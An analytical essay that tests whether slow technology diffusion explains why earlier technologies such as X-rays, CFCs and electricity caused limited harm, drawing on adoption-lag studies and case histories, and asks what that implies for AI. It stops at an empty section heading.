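# Slow adoption as an explanation of past technological safety, and whether it carries over to AI

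## What is the claim, and how slowly did past technologies spread?

Diffusion is the social process by which use of a technology spreads and deepens. Economists and sociologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to find out why some countries, firms or farmers adopt a useful invention years before others. It now also comes up in debates over artificial intelligence, because slow diffusion is one explanation for why earlier technologies did less damage than they might have.

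The claim is that past technologies proved survivable partly because they spread slowly, which gave people time to write rules, learn skills and build safer designs before the harm grew large. People draw opposite conclusions about AI from this claim. Some researchers expect AI to spread over decades, as other technologies did, and find that reassuring. Others think AI is spreading at record speed, so any protection that slow adoption once gave may be gone.

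### Counting survivals and explaining them

One argument from history is that railways, electricity, cars and aircraft each alarmed some people, humanity survived them all, and so it will probably survive the next technology too. This is an induction from past cases, and it doesn't require an explanation of why they turned out well.

This is a weak induction, though. Suppose there have been thirty major technologies and no catastrophe. If each had carried an independent 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all thirty would still have been about 5 percent. At the conventional 95 percent confidence level, then, a perfect record does not rule out a risk of nearly one in ten from the thirty-first. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be here to compile it if one of the thirty had ended civilisation. And the induction assumes that the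 next technology resembles the earlier ones in risk, which is what people dispute when they say that AI is different.

The alternative is to ask what made those technologies survivable and whether it is still present. Someone who has walked across a frozen lake on thirty winter mornings could judge whether the ice is safe in April by counting those crossings or by drilling a hole and measuring the ice. The measurement is a much better guide, because the ice may have thinned since winter.

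Reasoning of this second kind can work with few cases, and it can give warning of a change that the count would miss. But it depends on whether slow spread is what kept earlier technologies safe. They may not have been very dangerous, or law and engineering may have made them safe however fast they spread. In either case, evidence that AI spreads slowly would not be reassuring, and evidence that it spreads fast would not be a special cause for alarm. Slow spread may also have helped against only some kinds of harm, in which case the inference carries over to AI only for those kinds.

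The argument needs separate support for three propositions: that past technologies spread slowly, that their slowness reduced harm, and that AI is slow in the same respect. Economists have a good deal of data on the first, but they have not measured quite what the claim requires.

### The terms, and the S-shaped curve

To *deploy* a technology is to make it available to users, whether or not they use it. A telephone company, for example, deploys the telephone when it opens an exchange in a town and offers lines to the public. A household *adopts* the telephone when it decides to take a line. *Diffusion* happens as more households adopt the telephone and as those with a line find more uses for it. The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone in 1876, so a country whose first subscribers signed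 up in 1896 had a lag of twenty years.

*Intensity of use* is how much adopters use a technology, as opposed to how many adopters there are. A household that makes one telephone call a month and a household that talks for two hours a day both count as one adopter. The distinction matters when a technology can hurt people, because exposure is the number of users multiplied by their average use.

If one plots the share of potential adopters who have taken up a technology against time, the points typically form a stretched letter S. A few people with technical skill or a taste for risk go first. The mainstream follows once the technology has proved its worth and become easier to get, and the cautious come last, as the curve flattens towards its ceiling. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves of this kind in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn across the American Midwest, and much of the later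 literature started from his work. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), set out the usual formula, the logistic curve. In slightly different letters it is

S(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here S(t) is the share of adopters at time t, K is the ceiling, a shifts the curve earlier or later, and b sets its steepness. The curve reaches half its ceiling at t = −a/b, when growth is fastest.

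Early on, the number of users grows almost exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69/b. The climb from 10 percent to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b, so a technology whose users double every two years at the start will need nearly thirteen years for that climb. Both times depend on b alone. Changing a moves the curve earlier or later in the calendar but does not change how fast the technology spreads.

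Economists explain the shape in two broad ways. In some models, adopters differ, so a large firm with skilled staff may profit from a new machine years before a small one does. In others, a technology spreads by contact, much as an infection passes through a population, because each new user informs or reassures the next. Adoption in these contact models depends on what users report, and in principle they can report bad experiences.

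The S-curve describes only the number of adopters. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, assembled data on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and found that the logistic curve no longer fits once the measure includes intensity of use. The share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100 percent, but the kilowatt-hours a country generates can keep rising with its income and with each new appliance.

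### How long technologies took to arrive

The best-known estimate of how slowly technologies spread comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. The lag varied widely between technologies and between countries, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

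In a draft of the same study, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported a median lag of 35 years and a standard deviation of 39, with the average still at 47 years. On average, a technology invented ten years after another reached countries with a lag 4.3 years shorter. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before 1950 as after it, so the acceleration began long before the computer or post-war globalisation, which people usually cite as its causes.

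Nobody looked these lags up in an archive. Comin and Hobijn inferred them from the shape of curves. For each country they took a yearly measure of use, such as the tonnage of steamships, the number of cars or the output of electricity, put it on a logarithmic scale and allowed for national income. Stripped of the income terms, their equation has this form:

log of use = level + trend × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

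Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The last term makes the curve bend, because the growth it contributes in any year is c divided by the years since arrival, which is c/5 after five years and c/50 after fifty. Use therefore rises steeply at first and more gently later, and how fast a country's curve is flattening at a given date indicates how recently the technology arrived.

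The two economists estimated the trend and c from American data, which they trusted most, and assumed that both were the same everywhere. They could therefore fit the common curve to each country's figures only by moving it up or down, which changes the level of use, or left or right. The distance it moves to the right is that country's additional lag. They dated steam and motor ships from an American patent of 1788, and estimated from the fitted curves that the technology arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. Those dates give lags of 25, 80, 113 and 171 years.

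The method behind the 45-year figure has limits. Of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology in the draft, 836 yielded estimates that were both plausible and precise. Most of the others implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. The model fits Japanese shipping badly because it doesn't account for the Second World War, which destroyed almost the whole merchant fleet. The estimates also depend on the invention date chosen. The draft dates the internet from 1983, when its present communication protocol was introduced. Using the first network link in 1969 instead would add fourteen years to every country's internet lag.

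Later studies widened the sample. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years. Fink and colleagues extended the list to 31 technologies, adding electric cars, wind and solar power and three generations of mobile network, and found an average of 41 years, also across 139 countries. These averages are close, but the studies use largely the same historical data and nearly the same method, so their agreement shows that the result is stable when the sample changes but does not independently confirm it.

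Average adoption lags for five technologies, in years:

| Technology (year of invention) | Comin and Hobijn, 2008 draft | Comin and Mestieri | Fink and colleagues | 10th to 90th percentile of countries, Comin and Mestieri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph (1835) | 56 | 46 | 51 | −1 to 91 |
| Electricity (1882) | 57 | 47 | 49 | 16 to 71 |
| Cars (1885) | 46 | 36 | 39 | 6 to 65 |
| Personal computers (1973) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
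| Internet (1983) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 to 9 |

A negative lag is of course impossible, and the −1 for the telegraph is a reminder that these are fitted values with errors attached.

The acceleration is probably real, though the figures may exaggerate it. The data in the 2008 draft end in 2003, so a technology dating from 1983 could not show a lag of more than twenty years, because there is no estimate for countries it had not yet reached. The studies also select major technologies, and a recent invention counts as major only if it has spread quickly. The technologies that Fink and colleagues added give this some support. Solar power, which they date from 1954, has an average lag of 56 years, longer than the telegraph's. Electric cars have an average lag of 37 years, compared with 14 for personal computers, which have the same nominal invention date. But the cut-off dates cannot explain why cars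 had much shorter lags than steamships, since both were invented more than a century before the data end. It is safer to conclude that lags have generally shortened, but that technologies which need new infrastructure can still spread slowly.

Comin and Mestieri also asked whether poor countries were catching up, and found that adoption lags converged while intensity of use diverged. For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag fell by about 0.8 percent in Western countries and about 1.1 percent elsewhere. But their fitted trend implies that non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 at about 55 percent of the Western level, and one invented in 1920 at about 33 percent. The working-paper version of *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) illustrates both trends with two pairs of countries. Indonesia's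 curve for steam and motor ships lags Britain's by 131 years, whereas Vietnam's curve for personal computers lags America's by only 11. But the vertical gap between the curves, which reflects intensity of use relative to the size of each economy, is a factor of about two and a half for the ships and about five for the computers.

Their "intensity" is broader than hours or miles per adopter. It combines how many producers use the technology with how much each of them uses, because the two cannot be separated in national totals. The finding still shows that a technology's arrival in a country is a poor guide to how much its inhabitants will be exposed to it.

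Fink and colleagues report that the gap in intensity has closed and even reversed for mobile networks, with developing economies at 135 percent of the advanced level for the fourth generation (4G). But the underlying data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone. In the terms set out above, both this figure and the paper's average lag of only two years for 4G measure deployment.

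### Arrival in a country and spread within it

An adoption lag is mostly a period in which people in a country do not have the technology at all, so the 45 years were mostly not time that earlier societies spent adjusting to it. People without the technology are not hurt by it, but they don't learn from using it either. A country that adopts late does benefit from the brakes, fuses and regulations that others have worked out, but somebody has to go first, and safety is the most pressing question for them.

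The earliest adopters waited much less than 45 years. The 2008 draft lists how far each group of countries departed from the average for each technology, and its figures imply American lags of about 2 years for the telephone, 15 for cars and 20 for electricity. The long averages come largely from countries that adopted later. In Comin and Mestieri's sample, two-thirds of the country-technology pairs belong to countries that were in the bottom third of world income in 2000. If slow adoption protected Americans from the car, the protection came from how slowly cars multiplied on American roads after about 1900, which the average adoption lag does not measure.

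If a technology lies unused for forty years after its invention and then enters every home within five, its lag is forty years. If it instead goes on sale at once and takes forty years to reach every home, its lag is zero, but only in this second case do doctors, engineers and legislators get decades of experience with a small number of users before there are many. While a technology sits unused, designers may improve it, but there are no accident reports to learn from. In the notation of the S-curve, the lag belongs with a, the position on the calendar, while the protection that the claim describes depends on b.

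One also cannot recover b from the published lags. The estimates assume that, once income is allowed for, a given technology's curve has the same curvature in every country, so differences in pace after arrival can show up only in the lag or the level. Comin and Mestieri tested this assumption by letting the curvature vary, and in 94 percent of cases they could not reject a common curvature. That gives the assumption some support, but the national series are short and noisy, so a failure to reject is not strong evidence that the curvature is the same.

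The estimated 45-year lag includes some slow spread within countries as well as late arrival, though nobody can tell from these data how much. The draft dates electricity from 1882, when the first commercial power station opened in New York. The American lag was therefore zero in the ordinary sense, but the fitted value is about twenty years. The model defines the lag as the age of the best version of a technology in use, averaged over the period, so slow early adoption in the country where a technology began shows up as late arrival.

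The claim depends on how long a technology took to go from first use to widespread use in the places it reached first, and on how heavily people used it along the way. This can differ greatly from the adoption lag. American cities had electric light in the 1880s, but factories took decades to replace their steam engines with electric motors. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). Its adoption lag is therefore close to zero, but that doesn't show how many people in each country use it, how much, or for what.

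## By what steps could slow spread reduce harm, and when would it fail?

If slow spread protects people, it does so in steps. A few people adopt a technology, and it injures some of them. People notice the injuries and work out that the technology caused them. Engineers, doctors or legislators then find a remedy and put it in place before most people start using the technology.

Suppose a new gas heater gives off carbon monoxide in badly ventilated rooms. In the first winter 500 households own one, and two of them fall ill. A doctor traces the illnesses to the heater, the manufacturer adds a vent, and the next 100,000 households buy the improved model. If 100,000 households had bought the heater in that first winter, the doctor might have found the cause just as quickly, but about 400 households would have fallen ill by then.

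Any of these steps can fail. The doctor may mistake the poisoning for influenza, the manufacturer may blame the customers, and owners of the old model may never replace it. Slow spread only keeps the number of people exposed low while others fix these failures, so its value depends on how long the fixes take.

Testing the heater thoroughly before anyone buys it might not spare the early victims. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb and colleagues (2014) argue that tests cannot reproduce the huge number of conditions in which people use an innovation. They point to medical innovations that went through the best available testing but proved harmful once doctors applied them widely. They argue that natural selection limits such damage because a new variant multiplies only gradually while its success is still in doubt. This is a good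 argument for slow spread, but it assumes that a bad variant's harm becomes apparent while there are still few copies.

### Learning by use, learning by waiting, and time to build

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses an economic model of regulation to distinguish two ways a society can find out about a danger. *Learning by use* is information that comes only from using the technology more. If a brake fails once in a million stops, it takes about a million stops to find out, whether drivers make them in one year or in ten. *Learning by waiting* is information that comes with time, even if use does not grow. If a plastic pipe turns brittle after fifteen years, the first thousand pipes will reveal the fault as surely as a million would, but only after fifteen years.

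Slow spread reduces harm when a flaw takes time to appear. If pipes turn brittle with age, fewer people have them in their walls when the first one bursts. Slow spread doesn't reduce harm when people discover a flaw purely through use. If drivers must make a million stops between them to discover a bad brake, slow spread only delays the crash.

Some harms are both rare and slow to appear. A material might cause a disease in one user in 100,000, twenty years after exposure. A brief trial with a million users would miss it because the trial ended too soon, and a thirty-year trial with a thousand users would probably miss it because there were too few of them. Combining the two results would not help. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, too, wide use and long use can together reveal less than use that is both wide and long. Starting with a small group therefore gives little protection against such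 harms, however long the group is followed. Drug trials have the same difficulty with rare side effects.

Slow spread gives people time to build remedies as well as time to learn. A town may know that its wooden houses burn and still need years to lay water mains and train a fire brigade. Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose main results concern how a regulator should cap a technology's growth, model this as a chance that a dangerous technology becomes safe over time. They assume that the chance does not rise with the scale of use and may well fall, because harm is harder to mitigate once a technology is everywhere. That is plausible for water mains, which are easier to lay before a town is full of houses. It is less obvious for remedies that need money or attention, since a larger industry can usually pay for more safety engineers.

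### Delay and doubling time

A simple model, invented here for illustration and not fitted to data, shows how speed and delay interact. Use of a technology doubles every D years, and harm is proportional to use, so the total number of people harmed also doubles every D years. Each harm becomes visible T years after exposure (the latency of harm). People raise the alarm when k cases are visible. An effective remedy follows L years later (the response lag) and stops all new cases at once.

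When the alarm comes, the k visible cases are the ones that began at least T years earlier. Use has kept growing since then, and it will go on growing for another L years. The total therefore grows for T + L years after the kth case began, which gives

cases by the time of the remedy ≈ k × 2^((T + L)/D)

The table applies this to an alarm after ten visible cases, a latency of four years and a response lag of one year.

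| Doubling time of use | From first to tenth visible case | Visible cases when the remedy arrives | All cases when the remedy arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 17 years | 11 | 20 |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 20 | 320 |
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 40 | 10,240 |

All three rows have a similar number of visible cases when the remedy arrives, a few dozen at most. But the number of people who are ill and don't yet know it is nine in one row and about ten thousand in another. When several doublings fit into the latency period, the number of visible cases is a poor guide to the harm under way.

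Slow spread also doesn't make the warning come earlier. The tenth victim appears seventeen years after the first in the slowest case, and less than two years after in the fastest. A society where the technology spreads slowly stays ignorant of the harm for longer, but its ignorance does less damage because fewer people take up the technology during the five years of delay.

If there is no delay, so that T and L are both zero, the formula gives k cases however fast use grows. Otherwise, speed matters only through the ratio of delay to doubling time, so a society that halves its delay can let a technology double twice as fast and suffer no more cases. Monitoring that raises the alarm after five cases instead of ten halves the total. Shortening the delay by one doubling time has the same effect, and because that is five years for the slow technology but only six months for the fast one, a quick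 response helps most when a technology spreads quickly.

*In conclusion*, the final chapter of the European Environment Agency's second collection of case studies on early warnings, said that since 2001 the world had become faster at adopting technologies and slower at policy action on complex problems. If that is right, D has been falling while L has been rising, which is the worst combination in the model. But this is a general impression, which the agency gave without measured lags.

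The exponential formula fails as use nears its ceiling. The 10,240 cases in the last row require use to grow about a thousandfold after the tenth case begins, which is impossible if 1 percent of the eventual users already have the technology by then. Once the S-curve flattens, new cases arrive at a steady rate, and each further year of delay adds the same number. If a harm takes thirty years to appear, it hardly matters whether a technology reaches everyone in ten years or twenty, because everyone is exposed before the first warning either way.

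The model also holds the response lag, L, fixed, although speed may change it. The British scholar David Collingridge argued that societies know too little to control a technology early on, and that by the time they know enough, too many people have an interest in keeping it as it is. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this tension as real but weaker for some technologies than for others. If rapid spread creates those interests before the first warning, it lengthens the lag as well as shortening the doubling time, and the formula understates the harm from rapid spread. But a technology that spreads fast may also attract regulators and journalists sooner, which would shorten the lag. The model cannot show which effect is larger.

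### Conditions the harm has to meet

The first condition for slow spread to reduce harm is that harm grows with use, so that a few users cause little harm. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because using even a handful would be a catastrophe. Harm can also stay low for a long time and then rise steeply. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated hazardous technologies, describes calculations from the mid-1980s in which damage to the ozone layer grew faster than the concentration of the responsible gases once that concentration passed a certain level. When harm rises this way, a good safety record at low levels of use is only weak evidence that high levels will be safe.

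The harm must also appear soon relative to the time it takes use to double. Morone and Woodhouse report that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and that evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. A twenty-five-year delay would more than double the number of cases unless use took at least twenty-five years to double. Few successful products grow that slowly in their early decades.

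Then somebody must trace the harm to the technology. During and after the First World War, young women in New Jersey and elsewhere painted instrument dials with luminous radium paint, using their lips to bring their brushes to a point. In 1924 a New York dentist, Theodore Blum, described a new disease of the jaw in former dial painters and blamed phosphorus. According to Lambert's history of radiation protection, *Radiation*, the pathologist Harrison Martland recognised that radium was the cause and began a study in 1925. The link was easier to find because the disease was unusual and the patients were a small group with the same job. A technology that slightly raises the rate of a common illness gives investigators no such clues. As Morone and Woodhouse point out, it may also get less attention because there are so many other possible hazards to investigate. American industry was already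 using more than 60,000 chemicals when they wrote.

A remedy must also exist and come in time to help. Morone and Woodhouse give the examples of polluted groundwater that takes centuries to recover and extinct species that cannot be brought back. In such cases, stopping new exposure does not repair the existing damage.

Finally, the harm to the first users must be bearable, and society and those users may judge that differently. Researchers followed nearly 3,000 of the dial painters and recorded 55 bone cancers, and about a third of the women died of some kind of cancer. The limit on radium in the body that protected later workers for many years was based largely on these women's cases. Society learned from a small group of early users, much as the mechanism requires, but those users did not benefit.

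### X-rays after 1895

Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and people began to use them almost at once. *Early victims of X-rays* (Sansare, Khanna and Karjodkar, 2011) reports that Friedrich Otto Walkhoff took the first dental X-ray, of his own teeth, two weeks after the discovery was announced. In May 1896, hundreds of people lined up at an exhibition in New York where Thomas Edison was showing his fluoroscope, a device for viewing X-ray images directly, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Clarence Dally The Man Who Gave Thomas Edison X-Ray Vision*.

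X-rays caused two kinds of harm, one of which appeared much sooner than the other. Burns and hair loss appeared within hours or weeks. In July 1896 William Levy, who wanted doctors to find a bullet in his skull, sat through exposures from eight in the morning until ten at night, and his head blistered within a day. News of such injuries spread quickly. In August the *Electrical Review* reported that a demonstrator, H. D. Hawks, had burnt his hands and chest, and it asked readers for similar cases. A maker of X-ray tubes replied the next day with two. The Boston doctor E. A. Codman later found 88 injuries in the published literature, 55 of them from 1896 and only one from 1901. Sansare and colleagues point out that reports may have fallen only because burns were no longer news.

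People noticed the injuries quickly but were slower to identify the cause. The tube maker's employee had blamed chemicals for his itching hand. Others blamed ultraviolet rays, static electricity or the patient's individual sensitivity. In 1897 a doctor reported that he had examined about 250 patients without seeing any ill effects. He may well have been right about his own patients, since doses varied enormously and there was no agreed unit for comparing them.

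The response to the burns took much longer, between seventeen and sixty-five years, depending on what counts as an effective remedy. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, worked out how to shield the tubes and published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to use as little exposure as possible. Many ignored him. According to Lambert, the German Radiological Society issued the first published rules in 1913, a unit of exposure followed in 1928, and British law first regulated the field in 1961.

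In the model, a lag of that length makes rapid spread very harmful, and slower adoption would probably have meant fewer burns. But lack of time was not the main cause of the lag. Rollins had a workable shield within about a decade of the discovery, and slower spread would not have led other doctors to use it. Slower spread might also have led to more deaths, since X-rays were valuable in diagnosis from the start.

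Cancer took years or decades to appear. Edison's assistant Clarence Dally, who had tested X-ray tubes by holding his hand in the beam, died of it in 1904. The Chicago pioneer Emil Grubbe, who noted skin injuries as early as 1896, died of it in 1960. By 1934, more than 200 radiologists had reportedly died of cancers that doctors attributed to radiation.

Yet the early safety limits addressed only the burns. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a monthly limit of one hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin. Lambert converts this to very roughly 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times the present limit for workers, and notes that nobody setting limits then seems to have realised that cancer would follow after a long delay. The burns gave people a warning, but the limits meant to prevent them left people too confident about cancer. A society can make this mistake at any speed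 of adoption, even if it watches early users closely, because the first injuries to appear shape its idea of the danger.

The delay was still causing deaths when X-rays were an ordinary part of medicine. Rollins had warned against using them on pregnant women, but doctors kept doing so until well after 1958, when the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked the practice to childhood leukaemia. A later estimate attributed about 75 cases of childhood cancer a year in Britain to the practice. This is the saturated case of the model, in which use had stopped multiplying and each year of disbelief harmed about the same number of children.

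### Chlorofluorocarbons before 1974

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds that manufacturers used as refrigerants from the 1930s and in aerosol cans from the Second World War. They do not burn, and they react with almost nothing. The refrigerants they replaced, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, were far more dangerous in a house. By 1974 people had about four decades of experience with CFCs, all of which indicated that they were safe. Slower adoption would have left more families with the older refrigerants for longer, a harm that the simple chain of events leaves out.

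In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a theory that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. Winds can take ten years to carry the compounds up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so each atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone to block it, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. Molina and Rowland expected each 1 percent loss of ozone to raise skin cancer by 2 percent.

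Nobody could have discovered the danger of CFCs by counting victims, because the cancers would have come years after the emissions, among people who might never have owned an aerosol can, as a small increase in a disease with another well-known cause. Measuring the ozone was not much easier. Its level can vary by as much as 25 percent from day to day, and Morone and Woodhouse report that most scientists thought direct measurement could not confirm the theory until about 5 percent of the ozone was gone. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* classifies the CFC problem before 1974 as a case of ignorance, rather than risk or uncertainty, because people did not even know what kind of harm was possible. When observers don't know what to look for, more use and more time do little to help them find the harm.

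Chemical research produced both the warning and the evidence that confirmed it. By late 1975, researchers had sampled the stratosphere with balloons and found that CFCs were reaching it and breaking up there at about the predicted rates. Others had split the molecules in the laboratory with ultraviolet lamps. Morone and Woodhouse think most scientists soon accepted the theory mainly because it could be tested step by step in this way.

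The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but by 1980 only Sweden and Canada had done the same. An American proposal to limit total production drew some 2,000 formal complaints and never became a rule. *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) reports that 24 nations and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to control the chemicals. They had no definite example of damage to people or ecosystems when they signed, according to The Open University's teaching material. Industrialised countries have banned production since 1996, apart from critical uses such as asthma inhalers. Joe Farman, who had reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the world had escaped more by luck than by judgement.

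Slow growth may still have limited the damage, even though it gave no warning. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council considered the effects of CFC production growing by 7 percent a year, or doubling about every ten years. At that pace, annual output would have grown about 2.4-fold over the thirteen years between the theory and the Montreal Protocol, compared with about ninetyfold if it had doubled every two years. Actual growth was lower than 7 percent a year, because sales fell for most of the decade after the warning. Slow spread can therefore reduce harm by producing a warning while there are few users, which did not happen with CFCs, or by limiting exposure until a warning comes from somewhere else, which to some extent did.

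### Which way the causation runs

Even if a survey of past technologies found that those adopted slowly had done less harm, slow adoption need not be the reason. People may have adopted some technologies slowly because those technologies were dangerous, or capable institutions may have both slowed the adoption of others and made them safe.

Danger can stop a technology from spreading. Edison was developing a lamp based on X-rays when the hair of his assistant, Clarence Dally, fell out and his flesh began to ulcerate. AuntMinnieEurope's *Was Clarence Dally a radiology martyr or victim* quotes Edison's reason for dropping the lamp, which was that "it would not be a very popular kind of light". In 1971 the US Congress refused to fund a supersonic airliner, partly because of noise and cost, and partly because the atmospheric chemist Harold Johnston had calculated that the exhaust of 500 such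 aircraft could destroy up to half of the ozone layer. Neither product spread or harmed many people, but it was the harm, or the fear of it, that kept them from spreading.

This reverse causation can mislead in either direction. Slow technologies look safe when one compares total harm, simply because few people used them. They may look worse than fast ones in harm per use, because people hesitate over dangerous things and rush to buy safe ones, and this could hide a real protective effect of slowness.

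Slow adoption can still reduce harm when buyers' own caution causes it, as when they wait until a machine has stopped injuring its first owners. But this works only if the person deciding whether to adopt can see the danger and is the one who would be harmed. Someone buying a can of hairspray in 1960 had no reason to hesitate because of the ozone layer. Caution therefore offers the least protection against delayed harms and harms to third parties, which are also the hardest to trace.

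Institutions are the other rival explanation. When Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, they considered luck, harms that had yet to appear, one-off reactions to particular dangers, and deliberate strategy, but not slow adoption. They mainly credited strategy, which included building in protection from the start, assuming the worst, and testing for danger instead of waiting for accidents.

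Parson similarly attributes the good safety records of civil aviation and nuclear power to a fairly small number of competent operators, several layers of protection in the designs, and almost no opposition to strict control. Strict rules may well slow a technology down, since a reactor that needs a licence takes longer to build, but if the rules provide the safety, the slowness is only a side effect.

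For ordinary pollution, Parson's account is closer to the slow-spread claim. Regulators tend to lag behind and then catch up. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Parson attributes these successes largely to scientists' existing understanding of how the pollutants did harm, and he counts the pattern as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay. Such an outcome requires both a known danger and a pace that regulators can match, and we can't tell from a good final record how much each contributed.

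The order of events can help to separate these explanations. If slow spread worked as the claim requires, people should have devised specific remedies in response to injuries among early users, and those remedies should have been in general use before most people had the technology. Radium limits roughly fit this pattern, but X-ray rules do not. Knowing why adoption was slow also helps, since reverse causation is less of a worry if people waited because of price or a lack of cables and roads than if they waited out of fear.

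A better test would compare places that adopted the same technology at the same time and under similar laws, but in which it spread at different speeds for reasons unrelated to safety, such as mountains or the price of fuel. If slow spread reduces harm, the slower places should have had fewer injuries in total by the time they reached the same level of use. Places that started later would not suit this comparison, because they could copy existing remedies.

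We can test the institutional explanation by looking at sudden booms. If use accelerates while rules and organisations stay the same, and injuries per use do not rise, slow growth was probably not what had kept people safe. If injuries per use rise during the boom and fall back once growth slows, slow growth probably helped keep people safe.

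## Did slow electrification make electricity safe?

Thomas Edison's company began selling current from its Pearl Street station in lower Manhattan on 4 September 1882. It was the first commercial central power station in the United States, and after a month it had 59 customers with about 400 lamps, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899. Half had it by about the middle of the 1920s.

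Electricity should be a favourable case for the claim that slow adoption makes a technology safe, because shocks and fires are easy to notice and people had decades to respond before most homes had wiring. But it supports the claim only if the remedies came before mass use, and came because adoption was slow.

### From Pearl Street to the farm

Approximate share of American homes with electricity:

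| Year | All homes | Farm homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 3% | – |
| 1907 | 8% | – |
| 1920 | 35% | 2% |
| 1929 | 68% | 9% |
| 1940–41 | 79% | 35% |
| 1950 | – | almost 80% |

The figures for 1920 and 1929 come from a study aid, Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, but they fit the better-documented figures for surrounding years. Between 1899 and 1920, the share of homes with electricity doubled about every six years.

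High prices kept many households from using electricity at first. Pearl Street charged about 24 cents a kilowatt-hour, while the average household paid 5.6 cents in 1932. Farms also had to wait for power lines, which cost utilities far more per customer in the countryside than in cities. The federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to finance those lines, largely through loans to local cooperatives.

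The number of connected homes understates how much people's exposure to electricity grew. Early household wiring mostly fed fixed lights in walls and ceilings, according to the Oregon History Project. In 1917 six large manufacturers agreed on standard plugs and outlets, and by the end of the 1920s about 60 percent of households owned an electric iron and 20 percent a washing machine. People hold irons and use washing machines near water, so a faulty appliance can hurt them in ways that a ceiling lamp rarely does.

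Electricity also spread faster in some places than national averages suggest. Pearl Street's customers doubled roughly every eight months, to more than 500 by 1884. The first serious trouble came in New York, where electricity was spreading quickly.

### Why factories waited

In 1900 steam engines still provided about 80 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along each floor, and leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

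The first factory owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms. This saved little, because the factory still worked as before. Owners later gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft ("group drive"), and eventually put a motor on every machine ("unit drive"). Unit drive removed the need for overhead shafts, so owners could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of production.

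That meant rebuilding, and David explains the long delay by arguing that owners could not profitably scrap factories that still worked. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) notes, in retelling David's argument, that architects and engineers also had to work out the new layouts for many kinds of plant. Electricity supplied under 5 percent of factory drive in 1899, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

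In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) found that manufacturing output relative to capital and labour grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. The gain came about forty years after the Pearl Street power station opened, a delay that Narayanan and Kapoor use as a precedent for AI in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. David and Wright attribute the gain only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

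David's study is about productivity, but it also makes reverse causation less of a worry here, because electricity spread slowly for reasons other than fear. Factory owners waited because their old plant still worked, and many households waited for lower prices or a power line. Fear did not deter city dwellers much either. *Fearing electricity* (Sullivan, 1995) describes a panic over electric wires in 1880s New York, during which most residents still felt unable to give up electricity.

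Slow electrification also prolonged a fire hazard in factories. Builders cut holes in the ceilings for the belts that carried power between floors, and fire could spread through those holes. A factory that kept its belts for another twenty years kept that hazard too, unless its owner paid for a costly enclosure.

### Overhead wires in New York

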